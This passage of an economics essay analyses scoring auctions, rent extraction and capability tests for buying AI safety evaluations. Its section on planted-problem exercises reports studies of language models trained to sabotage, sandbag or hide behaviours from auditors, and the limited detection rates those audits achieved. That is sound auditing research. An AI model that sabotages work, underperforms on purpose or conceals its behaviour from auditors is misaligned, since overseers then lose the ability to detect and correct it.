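One of their theorems covers evaluators whose capability doesn't affect their own profit. If someone has information that affects others but not themselves, and the efficient choice depends on it, no incentive-compatible mechanism is efficient. The reason is the same one we saw for hidden capability.

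Jehiel and Moldovanu reach this conclusion without requiring a balanced budget or voluntary participation, so even unlimited subsidies wouldn't help. Our buyer instead wants the largest gain for itself and must offer terms that evaluators will accept. The reduction to v̄(c) rules out the ideal rule, as their result does, but it also identifies the buyer's best rule.

The two aims can require different rules. In the 80% market, an efficient rule would create a total gain of 6.36 on average, mainly by always hiring a strong evaluator when one is available. A lottery creates 5.0, the most that any incentive-compatible mechanism can. Price competition creates only 4.6, but the buyer prefers it because it gives the buyer a larger share.

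Jehiel and Moldovanu's main theorem is more surprising, because it applies even when every piece of private information affects its owner's payoff. Suppose an evaluator can do either a cyber test or a biology test, and privately knows how well its team suits each. One more unit of suitability for either test raises the evaluator's own payoff by 1, but it raises the total gain by 4 for the cyber test and by 2 for the biology test.

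The two tests create the same total gain if the team's suitability is 1 for cyber and 2 for biology, or 2 for cyber and 4 for biology. In both cases, an efficient mechanism must leave the evaluator indifferent between the tests, since a tiny change in suitability should change its choice. This requires paying 1 more for the cyber test in the first case and 2 more in the second, which no fixed pair of payments can do. An efficient mechanism would need the evaluator's own trade-off between the tests to match the trade-off for the total gain, which would be a coincidence.

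Jehiel and Moldovanu also explain when one index is enough. If an evaluator cares only about whether it wins or loses a single job, its private information can be reduced to one number, such as its cost or net cost. If it cares which of three or more outcomes occurs, there may be no consistent way to do this. For example, an evaluator that wants flaws found might prefer losing to a careful rival over losing to a careless one. A company hiring such an evaluator, even for a single job, can't assume that one index describes it.

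Timing may solve this problem. Zik considers a government selling a plant to a firm that can learn its marginal cost and its fixed cost through separate tests. If the firm knows both before the sale begins, the government can't ensure an efficient outcome. The government can ensure one if it lets the firm learn its marginal cost, sells the firm an option to buy the plant at a chosen price, and only then lets the firm learn its fixed cost.

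An AI company could similarly sign agreements with evaluators before the evaluators know how busy they will be. But in Zik's model, both pieces of information affect the firm's own valuation. If capability doesn't affect an evaluator's profit or help predict its later cost, strong and weak evaluators will choose the same early agreements too.

### When rivals know something useful

We have assumed that an evaluator can't learn anything about its rivals from its own capability. *Efficient Auction Mechanisms with Interdependent Valuations and Multidimensional Signals* shows that, under fairly general conditions, a modified second-price auction can be efficient when bidders' information is related. The buyer must pay the bidders extra, but these payments can be very small if each bidder is "informationally small", meaning roughly that its information adds little to what the others already know.

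This method works poorly for an evaluator's knowledge of its own skill, because its rivals usually know much less about that skill. Rivals may know more in a field where staff move between a few organisations, but a rival bidding for the same contract has a reason to understate the evaluator's skill.

Herweg and Schmidt (2018), in *Bayesian Implementation and Rent Extraction in a Multi-Dimensional Procurement Problem*, study a case where a buyer can elicit a second secret. Two sellers each know their own costs and may also notice a flaw in the buyer's design. In a price-only auction, a seller that notices the flaw does best to keep quiet, bid low and charge for fixing it after winning.

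The buyer can discourage sellers from hiding flaws by paying a seller less if it reports no flaw and its rival reports one. Suppose half of all designs have a flaw, and each seller notices an existing flaw with a probability of 80%. A seller that has noticed a flaw thinks its rival has an 80% chance of having noticed it too. A seller that has noticed nothing puts the chance at only 13%. A seller hiding a flaw therefore expects to be paid less much more often than an honest seller that saw none. The sellers can't lose money overall, but the buyer can take away the profit they would earn from their private information about costs. If the sellers' knowledge of the flaw is correlated strongly enough, the buyer doesn't have to pay extra for reports.

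An AI company could use this method to learn about mistakes in its test plan, such as a task that a model can pass by cheating. An evaluator can point to the mistake, rival evaluators may have noticed it too, and hiding it could earn the evaluator more in a later renegotiation. An evaluator's claim to be good at finding flaws has none of these features. A weak evaluator can make that claim as easily as a strong one, and a rival's skill is no evidence for or against it.

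## Scoring bids on price and promised work: when one index is enough and when it fails

A contract can specify how much work an evaluator does, though it can't make the evaluator good at finding flaws. Apollo Research, for example, agreed to send OpenAI six people for four months. A buyer can check such a promise, whether it concerns expert hours, attack attempts or the number of fields covered. Below, w stands for the promised amount of work.

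To compare such promises, the buyer can hold a scoring auction. It publishes a scoring formula, each evaluator offers an amount of work at a price, and the highest-scoring offer wins. In a first-score auction, the winner's final contract must score at least as high as its offer. In a second-score auction, the contract only has to match the runner-up's score, so the winner can charge more than it bid.

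American highway agencies buy roadworks this way when delays are costly. For each day the contractor asks for, they add a charge to the bid for the time drivers lose. *Properties of scoring auctions* (Asker and Cantillon, 2008) reports that 38 states used the method for large, urgent projects by 2003. A 2004 European Union directive required public buyers that look beyond price to publish the weight of each criterion in advance.

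### Why the best score undervalues work

Suppose a company buys w weeks of an expert's time, and the work is worth 10√w, in units of $10,000. Four weeks are then worth $200,000 and 25 weeks $500,000. Each extra week adds less than the one before because testers tend to find the easiest flaws first.

Evaluators differ only in their weekly cost, b, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000. If the score gives full credit for the value of the work, an evaluator does best to add weeks until another one would cost more than it is worth. It therefore offers 25/b² weeks, with b in units of $10,000.

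These offers create the largest total gain, but they leave evaluators with large rents. An evaluator with a weekly cost of $15,000 offers 11.1 weeks. A rival with a weekly cost of $10,000 could pose as this evaluator and save $5,000 a week, or about $56,000 in all. If the more expensive evaluator promised only 6.25 weeks, the rival would gain only about $31,000 by posing as it, so the buyer could pay the rival less.

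The buyer should therefore count each week at its virtual cost, b + F(b)/f(b), which is 2b − 1 here. This reduces the best amount of work to 25/(2b − 1)² weeks.

| Weekly cost | Weeks offered with full credit | Weeks in the buyer's best contract |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 25 | 25 |
| $15,000 | 11.1 | 6.25 |
| $20,000 | 6.25 | 2.8 |

The buyer can get evaluators to choose the shorter contracts by publishing the score 5√w + w/2 minus the price. Going from 6.25 to 11.1 weeks is worth $83,000 to the buyer, but the score credits the evaluator with only $66,000. An evaluator whose costs are $15,000 a week would spend $73,000 on the extra weeks, so it doesn't offer them.

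Yeon-Koo Che proved in 1993 that a scoring auction of this kind is the buyer's best mechanism when evaluators differ in a single cost like this. Asker and Cantillon (2010), in *Procurement when price and quality matter*, add that the right discount on quality in such models doesn't depend on how many suppliers compete, so the buyer can set the contract terms first and then use the auction to choose the supplier.

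With two evaluators, the averages are as follows.

| Score | Value of the work | Payment | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit for work | $386,000 | $233,000 | $153,000 |
| Best score for the buyer | $324,000 | $162,000 | $162,000 |

The best score gains the company about $9,000, but the evaluation is worth $62,000 less. If the work protects outsiders as much as it protects the company, outsiders also lose $62,000, so a government would want the score to give more credit for work.

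The company also has to stick to its score, just as it would to a reserve price. Once it has chosen an evaluator with a weekly cost of $15,000, both sides would gain from adding a few weeks to the contract. But if evaluators expect the company to add them, the shorter contract no longer reduces rents. Asker and Cantillon suggest that a private buyer could commit to the score by signing a contract with the bidders before the auction and letting an outside auditor check that it complied.

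Evaluators may have to pay for some of the work before they know whether they have won, such as building a test to show in their proposal. *Scoring and Favoritism in Optimal Procurement Design* (2024) finds that, under mild conditions, a scoring auction is still the best of the procedures that treat evaluators alike. But the best scoring rule then depends on the number of bidders.

### Reducing several costs to one number

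Evaluators also have fixed costs, such as setting up secure systems or learning how a client's models work. Suppose evaluator A has a fixed cost of $150,000 and a weekly cost of $10,000, while evaluator B has a fixed cost of $25,000 and a weekly cost of $20,000. Each evaluator's costs are private.

The buyer announces the score φ(w) − t, where φ(w) is the credit for work and t is the price. A winner that has to reach a score of z can charge at most φ(w) − z, so its profit is

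φ(w) − cost(w) − z.

The required score z is subtracted from φ(w) − cost(w), so it doesn't affect the best amount of work. If k is the largest possible value of this difference before z is subtracted, the winner's profit is k − z. Asker and Cantillon call k the evaluator's pseudotype.

If the score gives full credit, A does best with 25 weeks, which are worth $500,000 and cost it $400,000. B does best with 6.25 weeks, which are worth $250,000 and cost it $150,000, so both have a pseudotype of $100,000.

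Asker and Cantillon prove that only pseudotypes matter for the equilibrium. In any equilibrium, evaluators with the same pseudotype have the same chance of winning and face the same required score on average, except in cases with zero probability. An evaluator can therefore work out its pseudotype, find the best bid in an ordinary auction for an object worth that much to it, and make any offer whose score equals that bid. The proof resembles the earlier one about hidden capability, with the pseudotype in place of cost.

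The theorem requires the score to be linear in price. Otherwise, the required score would affect how much work the winner does. *Scoring Auctions with Coarse Beliefs* (2024) lists several scores that buyers use in practice, including the ratio of price to quality. Suppose our buyer ranks offers by the value of the work per dollar.

| Required value per dollar | A's work | A's profit | B's work | B's profit |
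|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 25 weeks | $100,000 | 6.25 weeks | $100,000 |
| $1.20 | 17.4 weeks | $24,000 | 4.3 weeks | $62,000 |

A and B earn the same at a ratio of $1.00, but B earns far more at $1.20. This couldn't happen with a score that is linear in price, because two evaluators that earn the same at one required score would earn the same at every other. With a ratio, we can therefore no longer predict how evaluators will bid from their pseudotypes.

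The evaluators' costs must also be independent of one another. Suppose a shortage of cybersecurity experts raises everyone's weekly costs. B, whose weekly cost is high, guesses that its rivals' costs are high too, while A, whose weekly cost is low, expects tougher competition. In a first-score auction, the two may then bid differently even though they have the same pseudotype. A second-score auction avoids this problem because each evaluator's best bid doesn't depend on what it believes about its rivals.

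Related costs can also change which mechanism is best. In *The design of multidimensional auctions* (1997), Branco studies a special case and finds that the buyer needs two stages, first selecting a firm and then bargaining with it over quality.

Finally, evaluators must care only about whether they win and on what terms. Jehiel and Moldovanu showed that one number may not describe an evaluator that also cares which rival gets the job.

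### Scoring compared with simpler rules

A buyer could instead require a minimum amount of work and accept the lowest price. If A and B are the only bidders, the best minimum is 12.5 weeks, which would cost either of them $275,000. The work is worth about $354,000 to the buyer, who gains $79,000. With a second-score auction that gives full credit, the buyer gains $100,000 because each evaluator can offer the amount of work that suits its costs. Asker and Cantillon prove that full-credit scoring always beats a minimum standard on average when the bidders look alike to the buyer.

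Some buyers say they care about quality but don't reveal how they will compare offers. Asker and Cantillon call this a beauty contest. In a sealed-bid contest where the winner only has to match the runner-up, the buyer does worse than with a published score, because evaluators must guess what the buyer wants. The two methods give the same result if bidding is open and evaluators can keep improving their offers in tiny steps, but this could take a great many offers.

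A scoring auction can also allow for an evaluator that learns its weekly cost only after it wins. The contract can bind the evaluator to its score instead of its exact offer, so if its experts turn out to be expensive, it can do fewer weeks of work for a lower price. American highway agencies allow something similar by paying for early completion and charging for delay.

### When the buyer should choose between equals

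If the score gives full credit for promised work, the buyer has no reason to prefer A to B. But if the buyer often hires A, it may have to pay other evaluators more.

To see why, suppose two evaluators compete and each is one of four types. The buyer knows how common each type is but not which type either evaluator is.

| Type | Fixed cost | Weekly cost | Share of evaluators | Surplus at the best amount of work |
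|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $150,000 | $10,000 | 30% | $100,000 |
| B | $25,000 | $20,000 | 30% | $100,000 |
| C | $25,000 | $10,000 | 10% | $225,000 |
| D | $150,000 | $20,000 | 30% | −$25,000 |

The buyer never hires D, because D's work costs more than it is worth. The buyer always hires C if it can. It doesn't need to pay A or B any rent, since neither can profit by posing as the other. B's contract pays $150,000 for 6.25 weeks of work, which would cost A $212,500. A's contract pays $400,000 for 25 weeks of work, which would cost B $525,000.

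C has lower costs than A or B. It could pose as A, do A's work for $275,000 and keep $125,000, or pose as B, do B's work for $87,500 and keep $62,500. The buyer therefore has to let C earn at least $125,000 by bidding honestly.

If the buyer chooses at random when it faces A and B, each of these types wins 60% of the time, and C could expect $75,000 by posing as A. If the buyer instead always picks B over A, A wins only 45% of the time and B wins 75%. C can then expect $56,250 by posing as A and about $47,000 by posing as B, so the buyer can cut C's expected profit to $56,250. This raises the buyer's average gain from $99,750 to $103,500.

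C is one third as common as A, so each hire of A costs the buyer a third of $125,000, or about $42,000, in extra rent. This reduces A's virtual surplus to about $58,000. C gains more by posing as A than as B, so hiring B slightly more often doesn't raise C's rent, and B's virtual surplus is its full $100,000.

The buyer can put B ahead by changing the score. A's extra 18.75 weeks are worth $250,000, but A will offer them for any credit above $187,500. At a credit of $220,000, A and B still choose the same amounts of work, and B scores higher. But an evaluator with A's weekly cost and a fixed cost of $120,000 would now tie with B, and the buyer may not want to treat them as equals either. In a market with many possible combinations of costs, any score produces ties between evaluators that lead to different rents.

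The right choice also depends on the number of bidders. With three evaluators and B still ahead of A, type A would win only 21% of the time and type B 57%. C would expect about $26,000 by posing as A and $36,000 by posing as B. Now B's contract determines the rent, so the buyer has a reason to shorten that contract. The best rule cuts B's work from 6.25 weeks to about five and puts A ahead of B about 4% of the time.

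A company that kept the two-bidder rule would lose only about $1,600 of a possible $122,000. In this example, attracting the third bidder matters much more than adjusting the rule afterward.

### Asker and Cantillon's model

Asker and Cantillon (2010) solve the general version of this problem. Each supplier has a high or low fixed cost and a high or low cost per unit of quality, which gives the same four types as above. A supplier's two costs can be related in any way, but costs are independent across suppliers. The buyer always hires someone, so even a supplier with both costs high can win.

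Even this small model is hard to solve. There are 12 ways one type could pose as another, and the buyer doesn't know in advance which of them its payments have to discourage. The solution takes one of 13 forms, and the full proof is 18 pages long.

Suppose the buyer starts from an efficient auction, and consider a supplier like A, with a high fixed cost and a low unit cost. If the gap in fixed costs is larger than the total gap in unit costs over the whole job, A is more tempted to pose as D, which shares its high fixed cost; if it is smaller, A would rather pose as B. A contract that discourages one of these lies may not discourage the other.

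The buyer responds by asking suppliers with high unit costs for less quality than would be efficient, as in Che's model, and sometimes by changing who wins. Asker and Cantillon mostly consider cases where A creates more surplus than B. They find that the buyer may still do best to rank B ahead of A, because hiring A can raise the rent of the best type, C.

We can see this in our example by reducing A's fixed cost to $140,000. A now creates $110,000 of surplus, $10,000 more than B. But C could still keep $115,000 by posing as A, which reduces A's virtual surplus to about $72,000. With two bidders, an efficient rule, which favours A, gives the buyer $102,000 on average, while the best rule for the buyer, which favours B, gives it $107,100.

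A scoring auction can often choose the right winner in such cases, but it can't fully control how much work each evaluator does. Fixed costs don't affect the most profitable number of weeks, so evaluators with the same weekly cost choose the same amount of work. The buyer's best mechanism generally asks B and D for different amounts. It may also hire D more often than a scoring auction can, since D always has the lowest score.

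### How much a scoring auction gives up

To measure the loss, Asker and Cantillon first compare the buyer's gain from the best possible mechanism with its gain from an efficient auction that uses the lowest payments that keep suppliers honest. They call the difference the strategic surplus, because it is what the buyer can gain by using the rules to reduce rents. They then ask how much of it the best scoring auction captures.

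In our example with the cheaper A, the strategic surplus is $5,100, the difference between $102,000 and $107,100. An auction that gave the buyer $105,400 would capture two thirds of it.

This measure has the advantage that adding a fixed benefit doesn't change it. If the same evaluation also brought the company a fixed benefit of $1 million, every rule would look almost equally good as a share of the total gain, but the strategic surplus would still be $5,100.

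In simulations with two suppliers, the best scoring auction captured more than two thirds of the strategic surplus on average. Asker and Cantillon tried 19 main combinations of the four types and, for each, varied the gap in fixed costs across its whole possible range. The table shows four of these combinations. It also includes a form of bargaining in which the buyer negotiates with one supplier at a time and can't return to an earlier one.

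| Market | Scoring auction, average | Scoring auction, worst case | Bargaining, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four types equally common | 82.5% | 38.9% | −153% |
| 80% are low on both costs or high on both | 82.3% | 59.3% | 56% |
| 70% are low on both costs or high on both | 90.1% | 75.6% | −7% |
| 80% are low on one cost and high on the other | 60.4% | 12.7% | −592% |

A negative figure means that the buyer did worse than with the efficient auction. When the buyer bargained, the average figure was negative in 18 of the 19 main combinations. Asker and Cantillon conclude that giving the contract to the right supplier matters more than fine-tuning quality, and that a buyer that talks to suppliers one by one often picks the wrong one.

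The buyer did much better if it could return to one of the suppliers for a final offer, because the suppliers were partly competing with each other. But there was often more than one equilibrium, and in some the buyer lost much of this advantage. A company that prefers to negotiate should at least keep two evaluators competing.

Scoring auctions did worst when suppliers with low fixed costs tended to have high unit costs. AI evaluators could well fit this pattern. A team with permanent staff and its own test systems may have large overheads but spend little on each extra week of work, while a small firm that hires freelance experts may have low overheads but pay more for each extra week. Even then, the scoring auction captured 60% of the strategic surplus on average, and a small company might not find the rest worth the cost of hiring an economist.

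These percentages are for the best scoring rule, which a buyer could find only if it knew how common each type was. Asker and Cantillon also tried a cruder rule that gave 95% credit for quality. This rule captured about 60% of the strategic surplus when it changed who won. When it changed only the amount of quality, it was sometimes better and sometimes worse than the efficient auction.

### Specialised evaluators

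Some evaluators are cheaper at basic work and others at demanding work. A small firm may be the cheapest choice for rerunning a public test, while a laboratory with virologists and secure computers may be the cheapest for a month-long study of biological risks.

Boone and Schottmüller (2015), in *Procurement with specialized firms*, study a market where each firm can supply some level of quality more cheaply than any other firm. If the buyer asks a firm for exactly that level, the buyer can pay the firm just its cost. No other firm can profit by posing as this one, because every other firm has a higher cost at that level.

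In one of their examples, firms' types are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and higher types specialise in higher quality. A firm of type 0.5 can supply a quality of 0.4 at a cost of 0.31, while the same quality would cost firms of types 0.4 and 0.6 0.32 each. A quality of 0.625 from the type 0.5 firm would be more efficient, but higher types could then gain by posing as it. The buyer therefore does best to ask it for 0.4 and leave it no profit. The buyer treats all types up to about 0.74 this way, so nearly three quarters of firms earn nothing above their cost and only the highest types make a profit.

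When evaluators have different strengths, the buyer can sometimes use those differences to avoid paying rents, even if it can't see anyone's costs. In our four-type market, A and B earned no rent for this reason. The buyer had to pay rent only because C was cheap at everything.

Specialisation also creates a new problem when the most valuable firms are at the two extremes. The buyer then asks some of the basic firms for more quality than is efficient, and some of the demanding firms for less. It may also have to choose a winner that creates less surplus than the loser at their contracted quality levels, because hiring the loser would require it to leave larger rents to other firms. After the auction, the buyer would be tempted to hire the loser instead, so it has to commit to the rule in advance.

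An ordinary scoring auction can't always produce this result. A firm that can reach a higher score than its rivals wins more often and makes a profit. A range of firms can all make no profit only if they have the same highest possible score, but then the auction can't pick out the better ones.

Boone and Schottmüller propose a "dual score auction" that achieves the buyer's best result. Under the optimal rule, as a firm offers more quality, its chance of winning falls at first and then rises. A company might have trouble explaining to an evaluator why a slightly better offer reduced the evaluator's chance of winning.

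### When a single score is still the best rule

One well-chosen score can also be optimal when suppliers differ in several ways. Zheng (2000), in *Optimal Auction in a Multidimensional World*, identifies a class of such cases. The main condition is that a bidder's value for a package can be written as one number for the bidder's overall strength multiplied by another for the size of the package.

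Zheng's model applies to a bargain over what an evaluator gets from the buyer. Suppose an evaluator will accept a lower fee in return for access to a company's internal models and computing power. It values x₁ units of model access and x₂ units of computing power at θ₁√x₁ + θ₂√x₂, and each unit of either costs the company the same amount to provide.

An evaluator with θ₁ = 3 and θ₂ = 4 does best to take 36% of a package of b units as model access and 64% as computing, which makes the package worth 5√b. An evaluator with θ₁ = 4 and θ₂ = 3 would reverse the split and also get a package worth 5√b. Both have a strength of 5, the square root of θ₁² + θ₂², so the company can treat them as equals. It only has to publish a score for the total size of the package and let the winner choose the mix.

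Under some further conditions, including one that rules out ironing, Zheng proves that a second-score auction with the right scoring rule and a minimum score is the best of all mechanisms. The right scoring rule differs from the buyer's true preferences. In this example, the company should charge more for access than it costs the company to provide, just as it undervalued work in Che's model.

The minimum score is essential. When bidders differ in several ways, Zheng finds that the best auction leaves some of them with no chance of making a profit. Only an evaluator that is weak in every respect falls at the very bottom of the range, so very few are near it. The buyer loses little by turning them away and gets better terms from everyone else.

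The fixed and weekly costs of A and B don't fit Zheng's condition, because a fixed cost stays the same however large the job is. Zheng calls the design of optimal auctions without this condition "a wide open question". A buyer facing several different fixed costs therefore can't rely on this result, although a scoring auction may still come close to the best mechanism.

### Promised hours and capability

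All these results assume that the work is worth the same whoever does it. This may be reasonable for roadworks, but the value of a week of testing can vary widely between testers.

Suppose B's experts have a 10% chance of finding a given flaw in each week of work, and A's have a 2% chance. B finds the flaw 48% of the time in 6.25 weeks, while A finds it only 40% of the time in 25 weeks. If the score gives credit only for weeks, A and B still tie, and A would win with the weaker test if its fixed cost were $10,000 lower.

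The company can partly correct for this if it knows that expensive experts tend to be better. An evaluator that offers only a few weeks probably has a high weekly cost, so the company could give less credit for extra weeks. But this doesn't help it tell a strong evaluator from a weak one with the same costs.

Counting something other than hours doesn't solve the problem. Asker and Cantillon warn that a contract covering only some aspects of quality can encourage suppliers to neglect the others. An evaluator that has promised 10,000 attack attempts could spend weeks inventing new attacks, or run 10,000 small variations of an old one overnight for much less.

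## Testing evaluators before and after they are hired

A buyer that can see capability no longer has to guess it from price. In the earlier 80% market, where two evaluators compete and most of the cheap ones are weak, the buyer gained $410,000 on average with bids alone. To work out what seeing capability adds, suppose a test now shows each evaluator's capability while costs stay private.

### What a perfect test is worth

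The buyer can now set separate prices for strong and weak evaluators, so an evaluator can only pose as another of the same skill. Strong evaluators include one cheap evaluator for every four expensive ones. If the buyer hires an expensive one for $300,000, a cheap one could claim the same price and keep $200,000 as rent. Spread over four expensive evaluators, this rent adds $50,000 to each hire, so their virtual cost is $350,000. Weak evaluators include four cheap ones for every expensive one, so the rent adds $800,000 to each expensive hire and the virtual cost is $1.1 million.

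| Type (in units of $100,000) | Value | Virtual cost | Virtual surplus | Chance of being the best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and strong | 10 | 1 | 9 | 19% |
| Expensive and strong | 10 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 56% |
| Cheap and weak | 4 | 1 | 3 | 24% |
| Expensive and weak | 4 | 11 | −7 | 1% |

At least one of the two evaluators is cheap and strong with probability 1 − 0.9², or 0.19. If neither is, at least one is expensive and strong with probability 0.9² − 0.5², or 0.56. The best available is cheap and weak with probability 0.5² − 0.1², or 0.24. In the remaining 1% of cases the buyer hires nobody. Its average gain is

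0.19 × 9 + 0.56 × 6.5 + 0.24 × 3 = 6.07,

or $607,000. A perfect test is therefore worth up to $197,000 for this contract. The buyer pays $39,000 more on average than it did without the test, but the work is worth $236,000 more.

The test is worth less in markets where the lowest bidder is more likely to be a strong evaluator. By the same calculation, it is worth $106,000 if skill is unrelated to cost. If 80% of evaluators are either cheap and strong or expensive and weak, it is worth only $31,000, because the lowest bid usually comes from a strong evaluator anyway.

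The buyer can ask both evaluators for their cost and skill, choose a provisional winner, and test that one only if it claims to be strong. A weak evaluator gains nothing from a false claim because it would fail the test and lose the job. The buyer then runs one test in three quarters of its purchases, so it can afford to spend up to about $263,000 per test, compared with $98,500 if it tested both evaluators first. Economists call this costly verification. In the model in *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019), a decision-maker can also pay to check a claim and learn whether it is true.

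### A test with ten seeded flaws

Real tests are imperfect. Suppose strong and weak evaluators are equally common, and the buyer plants ten flaws in a system. A strong evaluator finds each flaw with probability 0.8, and a weak one with probability 0.4. Each flaw found doubles the odds that the evaluator is strong, and each flaw missed divides them by three. Six finds and four misses multiply the odds by 64/81, so the evaluator is slightly more likely to be weak. Seven finds and three misses multiply them by 128/27, or nearly five, so seven is a natural pass mark. About 88% of strong evaluators and 5% of weak ones would pass.

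If everyone sees the test results before bidding, the buyer can treat evaluators that pass and those that fail separately. Virtual surplus is $780,000 for cheap evaluators that pass, $629,000 for expensive ones that pass, $319,000 for cheap ones that fail, and negative for expensive ones that fail. The buyer hires from the first three groups 21%, 51% and 26% of the time, and gains $566,000 on average. The test is worth $156,000, about four fifths as much as a perfect test.

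| Seeded flaws | Pass mark | Strong evaluators that pass | Weak evaluators that pass | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 74% | 9% | $115,000 |
| 10 | 7 | 88% | 5% | $156,000 |
| 20 | 13 | 97% | 2% | $184,000 |
| Perfect test | – | 100% | 0% | $197,000 |

The buyer has to weigh these figures against the cost of the flaws and of the evaluators' time. EquiStamp quoted $50,000 to $100,000 for an unpublished software vulnerability. At that price, ten flaws would cost at least $500,000, far more than a single contract could justify. Several buyers could share one set of flaws, but every reuse makes a leak more likely. If a weak evaluator learns where three of the ten are, its chance of passing rises from 5% to 29%.

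A test with ten similar flaws may be worth little more than a test with one. If all ten can be found with the same trick, an evaluator finds either all of them or none, depending on whether it knows the trick. Then 80% of strong evaluators and 40% of weak ones pass, and the test is worth only $60,000.

### Exercises with planted problems

Researchers have already planted problems in language models and asked teams to find them, mainly to compare testing methods. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise at Anthropic with five models, three trained to sabotage the company's work and two harmless. An automated system produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor, given two hours, then judged all five models correctly. The automated system alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because its summaries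 lost the clearest evidence among so many conversations.

The saboteurs in the previous exercise made no effort to hide. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder exercise, in which one team built five models and another tried to identify which of them were concealing their abilities. The three harmless models had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the searching team had classified one of the five correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. With 80 more person-hours and permission to retrain the models, it classified two correctly.

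These results show why a qualifying test needs harmless decoys. If the buyer counted only the planted problems found, an evaluator that flagged everything would get a perfect score. The results don't show which team was better, because the tasks were so different.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest collection of planted problems, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or a secret political loyalty. The researchers gave an AI investigator different tools, ran it 16 times on each model with each tool, and let it make ten guesses per run. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58% with the best additional tool.

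That tool worked far better on some models than on others. When the researchers planted the behaviour by training a model on documents describing it, the investigator succeeded more than 80% of the time. When they used example conversations and then trained the model harder not to confess, the tool's advantage over ordinary conversation largely disappeared. The ranking of the tools also changed from one behaviour to another. Summaries from an automated tester called Petri raised the number of successful runs from 17 to 41 out of 64 when the behaviour was deference to users, but lowered it from 60 to 37 when the behaviour concerned animal welfare. A buyer that seeded only one kind of flaw could easily rank two evaluators in the wrong order.

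All candidates should also get the same hints, because hints can affect their results. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), one team trained two nearly identical models, one with a hidden harmful behaviour, and another team had to pick out that model. In the experiments, which mostly used image-recognition models, one group of methods picked the right model every time, but only with hints from the team that had planted the behaviour. A contest described in EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* is closer to what a buyer needs, since 19 teams built lie detectors for the same competition and the organisers tried them on three families of models.

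### Faking a pass and failing on purpose

A weak evaluator may hire excellent freelancers for the test and send its usual staff to do the job. Cetemen and Dilmé (2026), in *Dynamic Test Design*, study a trial period in which a weak candidate can pay to perform like a strong one. Suppose that in each week of the trial, a candidate that performs well passes with probability g, and one that performs badly fails with probability b. Let H be what the contract is worth to the weak candidate, F what rejection is worth, and V what it expects from remaining on trial without faking. Faking costs k a week. For short enough periods, the candidate won't bother to fake if

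g(H − V) + b(V − F) ≤ k.

This caps how informative the test can be, since a more informative test gives a weak candidate more reason to fake. If a weak evaluator values the contract at $500,000, gets nothing from rejection or waiting, and would pay freelancers $20,000 a week, g can be at most 4%. A strong evaluator would then wait 25 weeks on average to pass, which is too long for a company with a release next month. Cetemen and Dilmé find that a buyer that can't commit to its future decisions either gets the right answer after a costly delay or decides at once and risks a mistake.

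The company can loosen this limit by making it less profitable to fake a pass. It could name the people who take the test in the contract and require them to do the job. It could also offer a small first contract, so a weak evaluator gains less from a false pass.

In the market where most cheap evaluators are strong, a strong evaluator may instead want to look weak. A buyer that sees capability does best by never hiring an expensive strong evaluator, because the price would tempt the many cheap strong ones to overstate their costs. But it sometimes hires an expensive weak one. A cheap weak evaluator can pose as an expensive one and so earns $60,000 on average, while a cheap strong evaluator earns nothing and would therefore fail the test on purpose. To prevent this, the buyer must let strong evaluators earn at least as much as weak ones with the same cost, which cuts the value of a perfect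 test from $31,000 to $24,000.

### Whom to ask for proof, and when

Sometimes the buyer can ask evaluators to report their quality instead of testing it. In *Mechanism Design for Cost Optimal PAC Learning*, Garg, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2012) design a Myerson-style auction for buying labelled data from people who privately know their own error rates. They prefer the auction to estimating those rates, because a bad estimate leads the buyer to overpay or to buy too few labels. But the auction relies on a known formula that links each person's cost to their error rate, so one number describes both. If an evaluator's cost and capability are both private and no such formula links them, the evaluator has to show its capability in some other way.

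Proof is often expensive for the evaluator too. In *Sequential Mechanisms for Evidence Acquisition*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2023, revised August 2026) ask whom a buyer should approach when candidates must pay for their own proof. The buyer in their model can't reward candidates with money, so the model suits a funder awarding one contract at a fixed price.

Suppose three evaluators are competing for a contract that would bring the winner a profit of $100,000, before the $50,000 that each would have to spend on a test to prove the value of its work. That value is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $1 million, and the evaluators don't know it themselves until they take the test. If the funder asks all three to take it, each has a one-in-three chance of winning, for an expected profit of about $33,000, so none will spend the $50,000. If the funder asks only two, each has an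 expected profit of $50,000, which just covers the test. The funder could then hire the better one, whose work would be worth $667,000 on average.

The funder does better to approach all three in random order, one at a time. It hires the first whose work proves to be worth more than $618,000, and if none reaches that level, it hires the best of the three. The average value rises to $727,000. The threshold v* comes from the equation

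1 + F(v*) + F(v*)² = 1/c,

where c is the cost of proof as a share of the contract's profit, here one half, and F(v*) is the chance that an evaluator falls short of v*. The left-hand side is the average number of evaluators that the funder asks, so it asks two on average.

The funder should also keep each evaluator's place in the queue secret. An evaluator that knew it was first would have only a 46% chance of winning and would refuse to spend half the profit on proof. One that knew it was last would have a 59% chance, because the other two must already have fallen short. If no evaluator knows its place, each expects a chance of exactly 50% and agrees to spend the money.

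With more candidates, the funder has to lower its standard. With ten evaluators, the threshold would fall to about $500,000, because each would otherwise have too small a chance of winning. If candidates differ, the funder should start with those that are more promising and can provide proof more cheaply. Those for whom proof is expensive may need to go later, when competition is weaker, or receive extra points.

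An AI company could avoid much of this by paying for the tests itself, but then an evaluator that knows it is weak would have no reason to stay away. Ben-Porath and colleagues assume that evaluators don't initially know their own worth, which is plausible for a new kind of test but less so for a team with a long record.

*Mechanism design for acquisition of/stochastic evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2026) studies a candidate that knows its type and chooses what evidence to look for, but can't be sure what it will find. Its main result is that when one item proves as much as everything else the candidate holds, the buyer can always ask for that item, whatever the two sides want. For an evaluator, this item might be a complete, tamper-proof log of its past tests. A few successful reports chosen by the evaluator would prove much less.

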